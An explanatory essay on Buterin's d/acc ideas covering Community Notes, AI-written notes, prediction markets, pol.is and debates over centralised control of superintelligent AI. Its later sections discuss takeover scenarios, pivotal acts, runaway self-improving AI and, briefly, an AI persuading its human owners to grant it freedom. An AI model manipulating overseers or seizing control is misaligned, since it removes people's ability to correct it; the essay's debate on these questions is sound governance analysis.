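Twitter's researchers tested the notes in an April 2022 survey, showing respondents posts that volunteers had flagged as misleading, some with a note and some without. People who saw a note were about 26 percent less likely to agree with the post's main claim, and the effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans. In an earlier survey the figure was 41 percent, compared with 22 percent for notes that the old rule selected. But the team used that earlier survey to choose among several algorithms, and the best result in such a comparison usually overstates the true effect, so 26 percent is the safer estimate.

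The notes had no clear effect when the researchers asked whether the post was "accurate". Wojcik and colleagues suspect that many readers accepted the correction but still felt that the post expressed a larger truth. This limits what the notes can do, because a reader can give up a false number and keep the conclusion it supported.

Twitter then showed notes to a random subset of users on the live site. Those who saw a note were 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or repost the post. The company was testing its own product, but random assignment makes this the strongest evidence that notes change what people share.

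Outside studies of total spread have produced conflicting results. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) describes one team that found notes cut the spread of misleading posts by 61 percent, then later found no effect on engagement. Timing probably explains much of the conflict. Researchers who compared posts with notes to similar posts without them found that reposts fell by nearly half once the note appeared, but by only about 12 percent over the post's whole life.

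### Few notes, and late ones

*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) tracked 437,396 notes from November 2022 to July 2024. X displayed 10 percent of them, but 30 percent of those later disappeared as more ratings came in, leaving about 7 percent of all notes on display. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reports that 13.55 percent of posts with at least one proposed note ever got one rated helpful. The share of notes that succeed has broadly declined since May 2024, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025).

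Community Notes works less well in small languages. In *Community Notes* (2025), a comparison across languages, the share of notes rated helpful averaged 10.9 percent in languages with more than 1,000 notes, but was only 5.83 percent in Polish. Of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes, 42 had none rated helpful. Some of the countries where these languages are spoken may need the defense most, since they also have few professional fact-checkers.

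*Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that half of the posts that got a helpful note waited more than 15.3 hours for it. Suppose half of a post's remaining views arrive every six hours. After 15.3 hours, 83 percent of its eventual viewers have already seen it. If the note makes the rest 30 percent less likely to share the post, total sharing falls by only about 5 percent.

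Buterin acknowledged in 2024 that some notes during the war in Gaza appeared a day after a false report, when everyone had formed an opinion. But he thinks the system should be cautious, and would rather "let ten misinformative tweets go free" than attach one unfair note. This is a good argument for keeping the threshold high, since the system could lose the trust that sets it apart from fact-checkers if it published a few unfair notes. He also values the notes partly as education, because each one reminds readers that a convincing post can be wrong and that they can often check it themselves. Even so, the notes are not a strong defense against a lie that misleads people within hours.

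Community Notes also works less well on difficult subjects. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) found that volunteers propose notes for hard-to-check claims as often as for easy ones, but fewer people rate them. Negative ratings didn't fall significantly, so people seem to skip the hard cases rather than argue over them. The notes therefore work best on easily checked errors, such as the novelist Stephen King giving a monthly count of Covid deaths as a daily one, an example Buterin described to 80,000 Hours.

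### Notes written by AI

A shortage of note writers is easier to fix. In June 2025, X let outside developers connect bots that write notes, but people still rate the notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) argues for this division because machines can cover far more posts, while people are better at handling breaking news and specialist subjects and at guessing how others will read a post.

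AI-written notes have done fairly well. In the field test described in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), 13.07 percent of an AI writer's notes were rated helpful, compared with 18.02 percent of human notes. But the AI had a higher success rate than 84.7 percent of individual human writers, so a skilled minority must have written many of the helpful human notes. The AI's notes also tended to arrive later and collect fewer ratings, which lowered their scores. By September 2026, AI writers had helped raise the number of notes shown on X by 86 percent, mostly on posts where no person had proposed one, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026).

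In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes. When an experienced volunteer flags a post, Grok, the AI model from Elon Musk's company xAI, drafts a note and then revises it in response to ratings and suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues studied all of these notes up to 5 May, covering 10,600 posts, in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026). Revision improved the notes, and factual corrections were the suggestions most likely to be included in the next draft. But Collaborative Notes succeeded less often than notes written by people alone or AI alone, largely because too few people rated them.

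Bots can write as many notes as anyone wants, but volunteers have limited time to rate them. X has begun using AI models to direct ratings to the notes most likely to succeed. This saves effort, but it also gives whoever trains those models some influence over which notes get rated.

### Who controls the notes

Buterin wrote in 2023 that Community Notes might be the closest thing to "crypto values" in the mainstream world, although it uses no blockchain. X publishes the code and the ratings, so anyone can rerun the calculation and compare the result with what the site shows.

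Because Community Notes' data and algorithm are public, Buterin could check a suspected case of interference from outside the company. In July 2023 a critical note disappeared from a post by a Chinese official, and some people suspected Musk, who owns X and has large business interests in China. Buterin downloaded the data and found that 40 of the first 50 ratings were "helpful" and 9 were "not helpful", but that later raters liked the note much less. The negative ratings had triggered a rule that raised the threshold for showing the note. He found no sign that anyone at the company had intervened.

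A brigade, a group that coordinates its ratings, could get around this check because X hides which accounts the raters use. Hiding them protects raters from harassment, but it also prevents outsiders from telling whether the raters are independent people. In the earlier example, removing note B would take 23 hostile accounts that pass as right-leaning and all reject it, because X removes a note only when its helpfulness drops 0.01 below the threshold. Those rejections would lower right-leaning support from 70 to 48 percent and helpfulness from 0.50 to just under 0.39.

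Buying accounts might not cost much. Buterin worried that someone could pay villagers in a poor country about $35 each for digital identities, or $805 for 23. The accounts would also need a rating history, because the published system ignored people with fewer than ten ratings and people whose ratings too often disagreed with the final result. A government has the patience to build that history. In 2024, Buterin reported concerns that large numbers of Russian accounts were getting notes about Ukraine removed. He suggested assigning raters to notes at random, so that a group couldn't all rate the same note.

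Unlike a brigade, the company also decides who may join, how the code changes and whether notes appear at all. In February 2025, after notes had contradicted claims about President Zelenskyy's popularity, Musk wrote that governments and traditional media were gaming the system and that he was working to fix it. Open code makes such a change visible but doesn't prevent it, and users can't switch to a different scoring rule on the same site.

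Other companies have since copied the method. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its fact-checking partnerships in the United States, and it now runs its own *Community Notes* on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. TikTok and YouTube have also adopted versions, according to De and colleagues. Several companies running similar systems are harder to capture than one, but each company still controls its own system. Volunteers cite professional fact-checkers in some notes, so platforms that stop paying for fact-checks may also make their notes worse.

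In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin suggested building something like Community Notes into web browsers so that it covers the whole internet. Platforms would then no longer control the notes that are critical of them. He also wanted wallets and browsers to warn people about fraud by default, as the MetaMask wallet does when it blocks sites on its list of known scams. Such a list depends on one company's judgment, but a user who distrusts it can at least choose another wallet.

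### How a price becomes a forecast

Buterin recommends prediction markets for cases where Community Notes are too slow. In a typical market, a share pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the share costs 60 cents, someone who thinks the event has a 70 percent chance expects to gain 10 cents and will buy, while someone who thinks it has a 50 percent chance will sell. People trade until the price settles, and observers read a price of 60 cents as roughly a 60 percent chance.

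During the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, Buterin found the prediction market on Sam Altman's future useful because it showed hour by hour how much each revelation mattered. In his story about a pandemic in 2042, a market gives a 60 percent chance of at least 10,000 cases, which worries the main character. People in the story can learn about the risk without having to trust a health agency's press office.

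A prediction market's price can be wrong even when traders know better. In 2025 people could bet on Polymarket, the largest such site, that Jesus Christ would return that year, and for a time the price was about 3 cents. Anyone who disagreed could pay 97 cents to receive $1 at the end of the year. The gain was about 3 percent, less than many savings accounts paid, so few people had reason to correct the price.

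Thin markets are a bigger problem for d/acc, and Buterin considers low trading on all but the most famous questions a major flaw. He hopes AI traders will help, since they could research small questions cheaply. Sponsors can also pay for accuracy by funding an automatic trader, designed by the economist Robin Hanson, that buys and sells at prices that move with demand. The sponsor's loss rewards people who bring information. In one version, that loss is at most $693 on a yes-or-no question that starts at 50 percent.

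A market this small is cheap to distort. To push the price from 50 to 80 percent, someone would have to buy 1,386 shares for about $916. If the true chance is still 50 percent, the shares are worth $693 on average, so the expected loss is about $223. Whoever pushes the price back can expect to earn the same $223, which is a small reward for investigating an obscure question.

### How accurate the markets are

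Joyce Berg, Forrest Nelson and Thomas Rietz compared prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small university-run exchange, with 964 polls from the American presidential elections of 1988 to 2004. The market was closer to the final result 74 percent of the time. The political scientists Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien replied that a poll records how people would vote today and isn't a forecast. When they adjusted the polls for the way early leads usually change, the polls did better than the market.

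A fairer comparison came from a forecasting tournament funded by American intelligence agencies. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to trade in a market or to state probabilities. Over 261 questions, the market was more accurate than a plain average of the stated probabilities, but less accurate than a weighted average that gave more influence to recent forecasts and to people with good records. Asking people for probabilities and tracking their accuracy can therefore work at least as well as betting.

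More money doesn't guarantee better prices either. Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang studied markets on the 2024 American elections and found that prices favored the correct outcome in 93 percent of markets on PredictIt, 78 percent on Kalshi and 67 percent on Polymarket. PredictIt was the smallest of the three and limited each person to $850 on a contract. The sites offered different questions, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but they are a reason not to assume that the largest market is the most reliable. In November 2025, researchers at Columbia University estimated that about a quarter of Polymarket's trading over three years was probably people trading with themselves.

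### Manipulators and insiders

In the last two weeks of the 2012 presidential race, a single trader placed about a third of the money bet on Mitt Romney on the exchange Intrade and lost roughly $4 million. David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi analyzed the trades and thought he might have been trying to make Romney's campaign look stronger. In 2024 a French trader bet tens of millions of dollars on Donald Trump through Polymarket. Many people suspected the same motive, but he said he had commissioned his own polls, and he won about $85 million. While the bets were open, nobody could easily have told whether either trader was trying to move the price or betting on his own forecast.

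Hanson and two colleagues tested manipulation in a laboratory by paying some traders to push the price up. Prices stayed about as accurate as before, because the other traders expected the distortion and traded against it. This is reassuring for busy markets, where traders have money ready to correct a false price, but less so for a local question with a few hundred dollars at stake.

Traders with inside information are a problem for prediction markets because they make prices more accurate. On the night before the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize announcement, the price for the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado rose from under 4 percent to over 70 percent, and she won. In January 2026 an account turned about $32,000 into more than $400,000 by betting that Nicolás Maduro would lose power in Venezuela, shortly before American forces captured him. Prosecutors later charged an American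 soldier who they said had helped plan the raid.

Early warning is valuable for Buterin's purposes, and a prediction market that paid people to reveal a hidden outbreak could save many lives. But the same payment rewards a soldier for betraying an operation, and an official who controls an announcement can bet on it before making it. Ordinary traders may leave if they keep losing to people who already know the answer, and the price then reflects fewer opinions.

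### Who decides what happened

Someone has to declare the outcome of a prediction market. On Polymarket, someone proposes an answer and puts up a deposit, and anyone may challenge it. If the dispute continues, it goes to holders of the token of UMA, a cryptocurrency project. They vote in proportion to their tokens and earn rewards for siding with the majority.

In March 2025 Polymarket ruled that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with Trump before April, although Ukraine hadn't signed one. One token holder had cast about a quarter of the votes on the outcome through three accounts. A voter with 25 percent of the votes wins even if everyone else splits 60 to 40 against him, because his 25 percent plus 40 percent of the remaining 75 makes 55 percent. Polymarket admitted that the result was not what its users had expected but refused to give refunds.

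Later disputes were mostly about what words meant, and people could agree on what had happened but still disagree about who had won the bet. In the summer of 2025, traders with more than $200 million in bets argued over whether Zelenskyy had worn a suit to a NATO meeting. Many newspapers had called his outfit a suit, but those who voted on the dispute decided it wasn't. In January 2026 Polymarket decided that the raid to capture Maduro didn't count as an American invasion of Venezuela.

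Bets can also corrupt the sources that settle them, because whoever publishes the deciding map or report becomes a choke point. In November 2025 somebody made an unauthorized change to the Institute for the Study of War's map of the fighting in Ukraine shortly before a market that relied on it was due to close. In March 2026 the Israeli reporter Emanuel Fabian wrote that gamblers had threatened to kill him unless he changed a report about a missile strike.

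Anyone can join, but power is concentrated, as it is at X. The company behind Polymarket writes the questions, and large token holders can decide disputes they have bet on. Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, settles its own markets, so traders know which company is legally responsible. A jury drawn at random from people with no bet on the question might suit d/acc better. Buterin proposed combining the two tools by having Community Notes give more weight to raters whose early votes match the consensus two days later. This would speed up the notes, but it would also reward raters for guessing what others will say, as UMA's voting does. It would therefore work only if the later consensus is sound.

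Buterin called 2024 a breakout year for prediction markets as an information tool. By February 2026 he was worried that they had drifted toward sports and short-term cryptocurrency bets, which give society very little useful information.

### pol.is and the word "defense"

The discussion program pol.is is older than Community Notes and uses a similar method. People submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's statements. The program groups people who vote alike and highlights statements that every group tends to support. In 2015 Taiwan used it in a public consultation on Uber, where supporters and opponents of the company agreed on points such as passenger insurance.

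The ranking differs from a majority vote. Suppose one group has 800 people and the other has 200. A statement supported by 95 percent of the larger group and 10 percent of the smaller one has 78 percent support overall, while a statement supported by 70 and 65 percent has 69 percent. Multiplying the two groups' shares, which is roughly what pol.is does, gives 0.095 for the first statement and 0.455 for the second, so the second ranks higher.

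Buterin wanted such tools for Ethereum, whose developers settle most changes in small meetings. In 2016 and 2017 the community used Carbonvote to measure opinion on more contentious changes. Carbonvote weighted each person's vote by how much of the currency they held, so a few rich holders dominated it. Buterin suggested counting other signs of membership too, such as attendance at events. He also thought such tools could make the institutions that govern AI more democratic.

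Buterin was right to concede that calling pol.is a defense involves some "shoehorning", and his alternative phrase, "democracy acceleration", is more accurate. Carbonvote needed a fairer way to count members, and nobody was attacking it. That phrase also fits much of what prediction markets do, because many wrong forecasts are honest mistakes. Community Notes is better described as a defense, because some of the posts it corrects are deliberate lies and some of its raters are trying to break it.

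Earlier writing on differential technology development rarely discussed information defense. Bostrom wrote mainly about weapons, pathogens and nanotechnology, whose victims would all agree that they had been harmed. The categories that Sandbrink and colleagues proposed in 2022 still apply to information tools. A Community Note is a defensive technology, a feed that ranks posts by agreement across groups instead of by outrage is a safety technology, and a different kind of network is a substitute technology. But the categories assume that people know what the harm is. A government could call censorship of its critics a defensive technology, and only Buterin's requirement of decentralization would rule it out.

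## The case against a single controller of superintelligent AI

Buterin could reject censorship as a defense against falsehood because he had an alternative in Community Notes, but he has much less to offer against superintelligent AI. In 2023, people who feared superintelligent AI were discussing two safeguards that each depend on a single controller. One was a consortium that would be the only builder of advanced AI, and the other was a "pivotal act", one decisive use of an AI to make the world safe. Buterin opposed both in *My techno-optimism*.

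### A consortium with a monopoly

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a treaty organization that would be the only body in the world allowed to build advanced AI. Their main reason was that a model might gain dangerous abilities during training, while other proposals would have developers test it only afterward. They pointed out that governments control biological weapons without waiting for somebody to make one. In their view, someone therefore has to watch the training and be ready to stop it, which requires one central facility and a ban on such work everywhere else.

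The ban would prevent anyone outside MAGIC from training a model with more than a set number of calculations, with a suggested limit of 10²⁴. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, took about 2 × 10²⁵, so the limit was well below what companies had already used. Cloud providers, which already track their customers' computing use, would refuse larger jobs. Member countries would keep a register of advanced chips and withhold those chips from countries that stayed out.

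Chips are easier to count than ideas, but programmers keep finding ways to do more with less computation, as Hausenloy and colleagues admit. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two thirds every year, then after three years a training run at the cap would achieve what today takes 27 times that much computation, which is more than GPT-4 took. MAGIC would have to keep lowering the cap, so its members would end up monitoring smaller and smaller computers.

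Inside the facility, researchers would start with models at the level of GPT-4 and try to build equally capable ones that they could prove safe. They would move on to stronger models only if they succeeded. The proposal calls this "differential technological development", so MAGIC comes from the same tradition as d/acc. Both would advance safe designs ahead of dangerous ones, but MAGIC would give the whole job to one organization.

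The facility would be cut off from the internet. Its scientists could go to prison for leaks, and non-compete clauses would stop them from doing similar work after they left. Miotti made the case again with Akash Wasil in *Taking control* (2023), writing that MAGIC would give the world democratic oversight of dangerous AI. So much secrecy would make this oversight difficult, since voters can't judge research they aren't allowed to see. Hausenloy and colleagues wanted every country to join the ban but few to take part in the most advanced research. A small country would give up any program of its own in exchange for a promised share of the benefits, such as new medicines.

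They left political feasibility aside and cited the Montreal Protocol as a precedent. But manufacturers had substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals, and a government that wants superintelligent AI for its army has no obvious substitute.

### One decisive act

A pivotal act is a single step that makes the world much safer permanently. In the usual version, one developer uses its own advanced AI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has done the most to develop the idea, argues that one careful laboratory protects people only briefly. He expects that about two years after the first developer could destroy the world, five others could too, and one of them would be careless. He argues that gentler uses of AI, such as improving public debate, wouldn't stop that laboratory. His standard example of a pivotal act is an AI that burns all the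 world's graphics processors, the chips used to train AI. He uses it to show how much power the act would need and doesn't propose it as a plan.

Supporters have also imagined an AI that copies fifty researchers' minds into computers and runs the copies at 10,000 times human speed. In one week, each copy could do about 190 years of work on making AI safe.

Supporters of this plan answer the objection that a few people shouldn't decide everyone's future by saying that the group should remove the danger and then hand all other decisions back. They think fixing one society's values forever would be a tragedy, as it would have been if the Romans had done it. They would prefer a competent worldwide effort but doubt that one will exist in time. Their aim is more modest than ruling the world, but nobody could enforce the promise to hand power back. An AI that can destroy every advanced chip can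 probably also protect its owners from anyone who wants to remove them. The AI also has to work safely the first time, since a mistake at that level of power might kill everyone.

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that such a plan does harm before anybody carries it out. If a laboratory intends to destroy its rivals' chips, the rivals will be afraid and hurry to build superintelligent AI first. He thinks it would be safer for many institutions to achieve the same result together, though he grants that coordinating them would be very difficult.

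Buterin gave 80,000 Hours a fair account of the case for a single developer, which is that somebody could actually press a kill switch and that countries and companies would have less reason to race. He suggested that a pivotal act might be to complete the whole d/acc program and burn every chip farm to buy a couple more decades. So he and Yudkowsky want a similar result, a world that is easier to defend, but they disagree about whom to trust to produce it.

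### Rulers who need nobody's help

Buterin thinks a successful AI consortium would naturally become a minimal world government. He fears such a government because AI weakens old limits on rulers, including the number of people officials can watch. In an interview, he described how Russian police let a protest go ahead, identify the participants from camera footage, and then, days or weeks later, knock on their doors at two in the morning.

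The other limit on rulers is that they have always needed people to carry out their orders. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. In 1989 border guards let crowds through the Berlin Wall. Buterin also quotes the pseudonymous writer 0xAlpha, who points out that even Hitler had to spend years trying to persuade Germans before he could start a war. A dictator with robot soldiers would not need this cooperation, and Buterin imagines one who gets angry online at 11 p.m. and invades a neighbor before midnight. If one body ruled everywhere, its opponents would also have no other country to flee to, and its rule might never end.

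Nielsen had largely overlooked the point about persuasion, but he found it convincing. He was puzzled that Apple, Google and Microsoft know far more about their users than the East German secret police knew about East Germans, yet behave much better. Laws, competitors and their own employees probably restrain them. A body that controlled the only superintelligent AI would have no competitors and might not need many employees.

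These are good reasons to fear a bad consortium, but a country can automate its police and army without one. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that central control might even delay military AI by reducing the pressure on countries to keep up with each other. Buterin agreed that the current race was going in a bad direction. His argument shows that a tyrannical consortium would be hard to remove, but not that there would be fewer tyrants without a consortium.

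### Whom people would trust

Buterin's main practical objection is that people don't trust any particular body with this much power. In November 2023 he ran polls on three platforms, asking whether people would rather delay advanced AI by ten years for everyone or let a single group monopolize it with a ten-year head start. On each platform he ran separate polls for a corporation, a government and a multinational body. A majority chose delay in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven of them.

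If each result were a coin toss, delay would win all nine polls about once in 512 tries, but the polls were small and far from independent, since many of the same people probably answered several. A bigger problem, which Nielsen pointed out, is that Buterin's followers tend to be interested in alternatives to government money, so their dislike of central control is unsurprising.

Large surveys from 2025 support part of Buterin's case. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed a representative sample of 2,000 American adults and reported that 64 percent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 percent favored fast development without regulation. Many people besides Buterin's followers therefore prefer to wait, though the respondents weren't choosing between waiting and a monopoly.

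The Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55 percent trusted their own government, 53 percent the European Union, 37 percent the United States and 27 percent China. These results count against the claim that people trust nobody, but they fit what Buterin told 80,000 Hours. He said many people might accept a monopoly run by their own government, but not one run by a major government picked at random. MAGIC would need support from both the United States and China, the two powers that people trusted least. The survey also asked only about regulating AI, which would give a government much less power than owning the only superintelligent AI.

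Wiblin and Buterin agreed that rogue AI and tyranny are both serious dangers, so much of their disagreement is about how to weigh one against the other. For example, a consortium might cut the chance that AI kills everyone from 9 percent to 4 percent but add some chance of permanent dictatorship. Someone who thinks the dictatorship would be as bad as extinction should accept the consortium only if it adds less than 5 percentage points of dictatorship risk, while someone who thinks it would be half as bad should accept up to 10. Nobody can measure these chances, so people rely on their own experience of government. Wiblin traced his trust in authority to growing up in Australia in the 1990s, and Buterin replied that he was from "Mother Russia".

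Wiblin asked whether someone could design a body that people would trust more. "That's a challenging one," Buterin said. He proposed keeping AI safety rules narrow, so that no faction could use them to impose its own culture, and exempting models that run on ordinary home computers. He also liked the British government's approach at the time, which was to learn how to test models before regulating them heavily.

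In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin wondered whether an outright ban on extremely advanced AI, perhaps with an exception for medicine, might be more popular than licensing a few companies. Developers would have to publish the models that remained legal, which would make them less profitable. Either a ban or a ten-year delay would require someone to inspect data centers all over the world. Respondents to his polls who chose delay over a monopoly did not have to say who would do this.

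### Many rival AIs

Opponents of central control usually want many people and companies to develop many AIs, so that none can dominate the rest. Buterin calls this "polytheistic" AI. He understands its appeal, since most political theory would recommend a balance of power, but he doubts the balance would last.

His doubt comes from Ethereum. Several teams write separate programs for the computers that keep its record, and each operator chooses one. Ethereum treats an entry as final once operators with two thirds of the money at stake have approved it. Suppose a flaw makes one program accept a false payment. If operators with 70 percent of the stake run that program, they can make the false record final. If they have 45 percent, they can't, but the remaining 55 percent can't finalize the true record either, so final approval stops until somebody fixes the flaw. If they have less than a third,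 the other operators can still finalize the true record.

Prysm, one of the programs that run Ethereum, once had more than 70 percent of the network. By late 2023 its share was under 45 percent, which Buterin credits to deliberate effort by the community and not to the market. That reduction helped in December 2025, when a flaw in Prysm blocked roughly a quarter of the votes and Ethereum kept running. By then, though, a rival program called Lighthouse had grown to about half of the network, so Ethereum again relied heavily on a single program.

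This was also a fairly easy case. Operators can switch programs with little effort, and Ethereum's supporters could appeal to a shared interest in keeping the network safe. But AI companies have billions of dollars at stake and don't want to send customers to a rival.

Buterin's larger worry is that an AI might improve itself. If two AIs both double in ability every year and one starts 10 percent ahead, it keeps that lead. The lead widens if better AIs also improve by a larger percentage each year, for example if each AI's ability x grows at a rate of 0.1 × x² a year, with the leader starting at 1.1 and the follower at 1.

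| Year | Leader | Follower | Leader ÷ follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 9.2 | 5 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 110 | 10 | 11 |

The follower is always about 11 months behind, but the resulting gap in ability is small in year 5 and very large in year 9. In the formula, the leader's ability becomes infinite soon after year 9, which can't happen in reality because chips and electricity would run short. The balance might survive if those shortages come early enough. Buterin also considers a sudden leap, such as a discovery that multiplies computing power by 100, which would let whoever finds it take over before others could copy it.

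Nielsen agrees that the balance probably wouldn't hold, because a few companies usually take most of the market in information businesses. Meta, the owner of Facebook, is more optimistic. Its *The Future is for Everyone* describes balance of power as "the foundation of safety" and proposes giving individuals superintelligent tools. Meta would gain from this approach because it is one of the few companies rich enough to build such tools. People who use Meta's AI could do more, but Meta would still decide what the AI can do.

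Buterin would be unsatisfied even with a stable balance among superintelligent AIs, because people might have no say in it. When he asked people to name a fictional future with superintelligent AI that they would want to live in, by far the most common answer was Iain Banks's Culture novels. Humans in the Culture live comfortably for centuries, but machines called Minds make all the important decisions. Buterin doesn't think *Star Trek*, where computers obey the crew, is a stable alternative. He compares the computer to an adult who is legally the slave of an eight-year-old and could probably persuade the child to sign a document granting freedom.

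Nielsen objects that people still run the world chess championship even though computers play far better than they do. But the rules bar computers from the championship, and spectators want to watch humans. A company or army trying to win has no such reason to keep people in charge.

### Merging with the machines

Buterin proposes building AI that makes people more capable instead of AI that works without them. His proposal starts with ordinary software such as image generators, most of which make a picture from a single instruction. He prefers tools that let an artist and an AI revise the picture together, and he told 80,000 Hours that he often needed about 20 rounds to get an image he wanted. A related design, the Open Agency Architecture, splits an AI's planning, acting and interpreting into separate parts and puts human feedback between them.

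The next step would be eye tracking and brain scanning, followed by brain-computer interfaces, which connect a brain directly to a machine. He expects these to cut the delay between a person and a computer from seconds to milliseconds. Later, people might use biology to improve the brain itself, and eventually copy their minds into computers. He calls such copying the ultimate d/acc for physical security because people could keep backups of themselves.

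He gives several reasons for this path. Somebody will eventually build a superintelligent AI unless a world government stops every small group with a few chips, and people using only their hands won't keep up with it. An AI is less likely to do something nobody wanted if people take part in every decision. The path also gives developers something to build, unlike a call to pause.

Wiblin objected that dangerous AI might arrive within five or ten years, long before anyone could merge with it, and that a human part might only slow the machine down. He argued that someone who wanted to fly from New York to London as fast as possible wouldn't build an aircraft around a bird. Buterin answered that flight is an easy goal to define, while intelligence depends heavily on dealing with other people, which humans evolved to do. He added that today's AI learns from text and video that people made, so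 in a sense engineers are already building it around humans.

That is a fair point about how AI begins, but it doesn't show that people will stay useful. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and each takes the AI one second to do and a person one minute to check. The AI alone takes 100 seconds, and the pair takes 6,100. If a brain interface saves five seconds of typing and reading per step, the pair still takes 5,600 seconds, or 56 times as long as the AI alone, because the person spends most of each minute thinking. A competitor willing to skip the checks would win unless the checks prevented very damaging mistakes. Wiblin thought somebody would have to ban AI that works without people, which he called a heavy lift. Buterin conceded that competition could still favor minds that were less and less conscious.

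The merging path also raises the question of who controls the devices. Buterin wants security-minded open-source developers to lead, because the devices could read and write people's thoughts. Nielsen doubts this would be enough. He had already argued that few people can change even an open-source browser, and he thinks people will depend more on toolmakers as technology becomes part of them. Second Sight, an American company, gave more than 350 people retinal implants that restored some vision, then stopped supporting the devices when it ran short of money. Published designs would have let another company offer repairs, but patients still couldn't have done the repairs themselves, and replacing an implant takes surgery.

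### Buterin's later essay on power

Buterin returned to the subject on 30 December 2025 with an essay, *Balance of Power*. ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes ‘Adversarial Interoperability’ Strategy to Combat Monopolies* lists his three centers of power as the state, corporations and uncontrolled civil society (the "Big Mob"). People want the progress each can bring but fear any of them becoming too strong. Clumsiness and leaks of ideas to competitors used to limit large organizations. He now thinks the advantages of size are growing faster than those limits, according to *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse*.

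His remedy is to spread technology deliberately, by law where necessary. He cites the European rule that made phone makers adopt a common charging port, and laws banning non-compete clauses so that employees can take their knowledge elsewhere. MAGIC would instead bind its scientists with non-compete clauses. He also recommends adversarial interoperability, which means building products that work with a company's platform without its permission, such as ad blockers or alternative apps for a social network.

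According to a summary on the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, he also wants projects to plan for decentralization alongside their business model. His example is Lido, a service that holds roughly a quarter of the money staked on Ethereum but divides the work among many operators and lets depositors block its managers' decisions. Its size therefore doesn't give any one person control of a quarter of the network.

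The essay improves on his 2023 position because it gives governments and companies specific ways to keep power spread out. It also applies the lesson of Prysm more widely, since he no longer expects balance to appear unless people work for it. But the methods suit phones and social networks better than an AI that improves itself. Suppose a law made the leader in the race above publish everything after six months, and the follower could use it immediately. In year 9 the follower would have the leader's ability from year 8.5, about 17, and the leader would still be 6.5 times as capable. To keep the leader's advantage below two to one, the law would have to require publication within about 33 days.

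Publishing on that schedule would also give dangerous abilities to everyone, including people who want to make a plague. Buterin answers that d/acc makes it safer for many people to hold power, because everyone would have better defenses. This hope is reasonable where defenses work well, as in cryptography, but much less so for engineered viruses.

In April 2026, the venture capital firm a16z posted *Who Controls AI Acceleration?*, a debate between Buterin and Guillaume Verdon, who founded e/acc under the name Beff Jezos. They discussed whether anyone can or should steer AI, and who benefits from open source.

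### How far the decentralized answer goes

d/acc has a decentralized answer if AI improves gradually. People could run modest models on their own computers, laws could make companies share what they learn, and developers could build tools that need a person's judgment. None of this requires a single controller, and most of it would be useful even if superintelligence never came.

In 2023, Buterin gave good reasons to reject centralized control of superintelligent AI, but he had no decentralized answer if one AI could pull far ahead within months. By his own account, rival AIs would not solve this problem, and merging humans with AI would take too long unless somebody enforced a delay. His objections still matter because a consortium that people distrust would have trouble getting countries to join and obey it, but the danger would remain even if everyone rejected centralized control.

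Buterin came close to admitting this in January 2025, when, according to Bitcoinist, he wrote that people "can't just accelerate the good" if superintelligence might be only five years away. He needed a way to slow dangerous AI without creating the single controller he had rejected.

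## The 2025 proposal for a pause switch on AI chips

Buterin proposed two measures in his January 2025 essay: legal liability and a pause switch built into AI chips. He recommended them for what he called "the least convenient world", where AI is very dangerous and superintelligence comes soon. He didn't claim to know that we live in that world, and he wrote that superintelligence might take fifty years.

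### Why faster defense may not be enough

The objection Buterin found most compelling came from people in AI safety, who argued that superintelligence might be only about six years away. That would leave very little time to build all the defenses d/acc relies on. PopVax took about five years just to reach its first volunteer. AI may shorten the design work, but people still have to run trials, build factories and put filters in schools. The critics concluded that governments also have to slow the dangerous technology, with regulations strong enough to upset powerful people.

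Extra time might not be enough against the "recipes for ruin" that worry Nielsen. He observes that people have usually handled dangerous technologies through a feedback loop, in which a worse threat produces a stronger response. The ozone hole led to treaties, and climate change led to carbon taxes and cheap solar power. He approves of d/acc as a way to strengthen this loop. But the loop works only if people survive the warning and have something to regulate, such as a factory. If one person could follow the recipe at home, there would be no facility to inspect, and the first warning might be the disaster itself. A pause on AI would slow the search for such recipes, since AI that speeds up research may also find them sooner, but it couldn't prevent their discovery forever.

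In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, doubt that defense can win even against less extreme weapons. They consider defensive acceleration as a plan for a world where governments mostly leave AI companies alone and dangerous AI abilities eventually reach terrorists. Retaliation can't deter a suicide attacker, so defenders would have to block every kind of weapon of mass destruction. Barnett and Scher call this "a very strong requirement" and expect some weapons, including biological ones, to be much easier to build than to stop. They grant that defenses could still prevent some disasters.

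This is a good argument against relying on defense alone, and the evidence on engineered viruses supports it. However, the paper summarizes Buterin's 2023 position, and he had already added a way to pause by the time it was published in May 2025. The paper's own favored plan is an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means for countries to halt AI development together if they choose to, which is close to what Buterin had proposed four months earlier.

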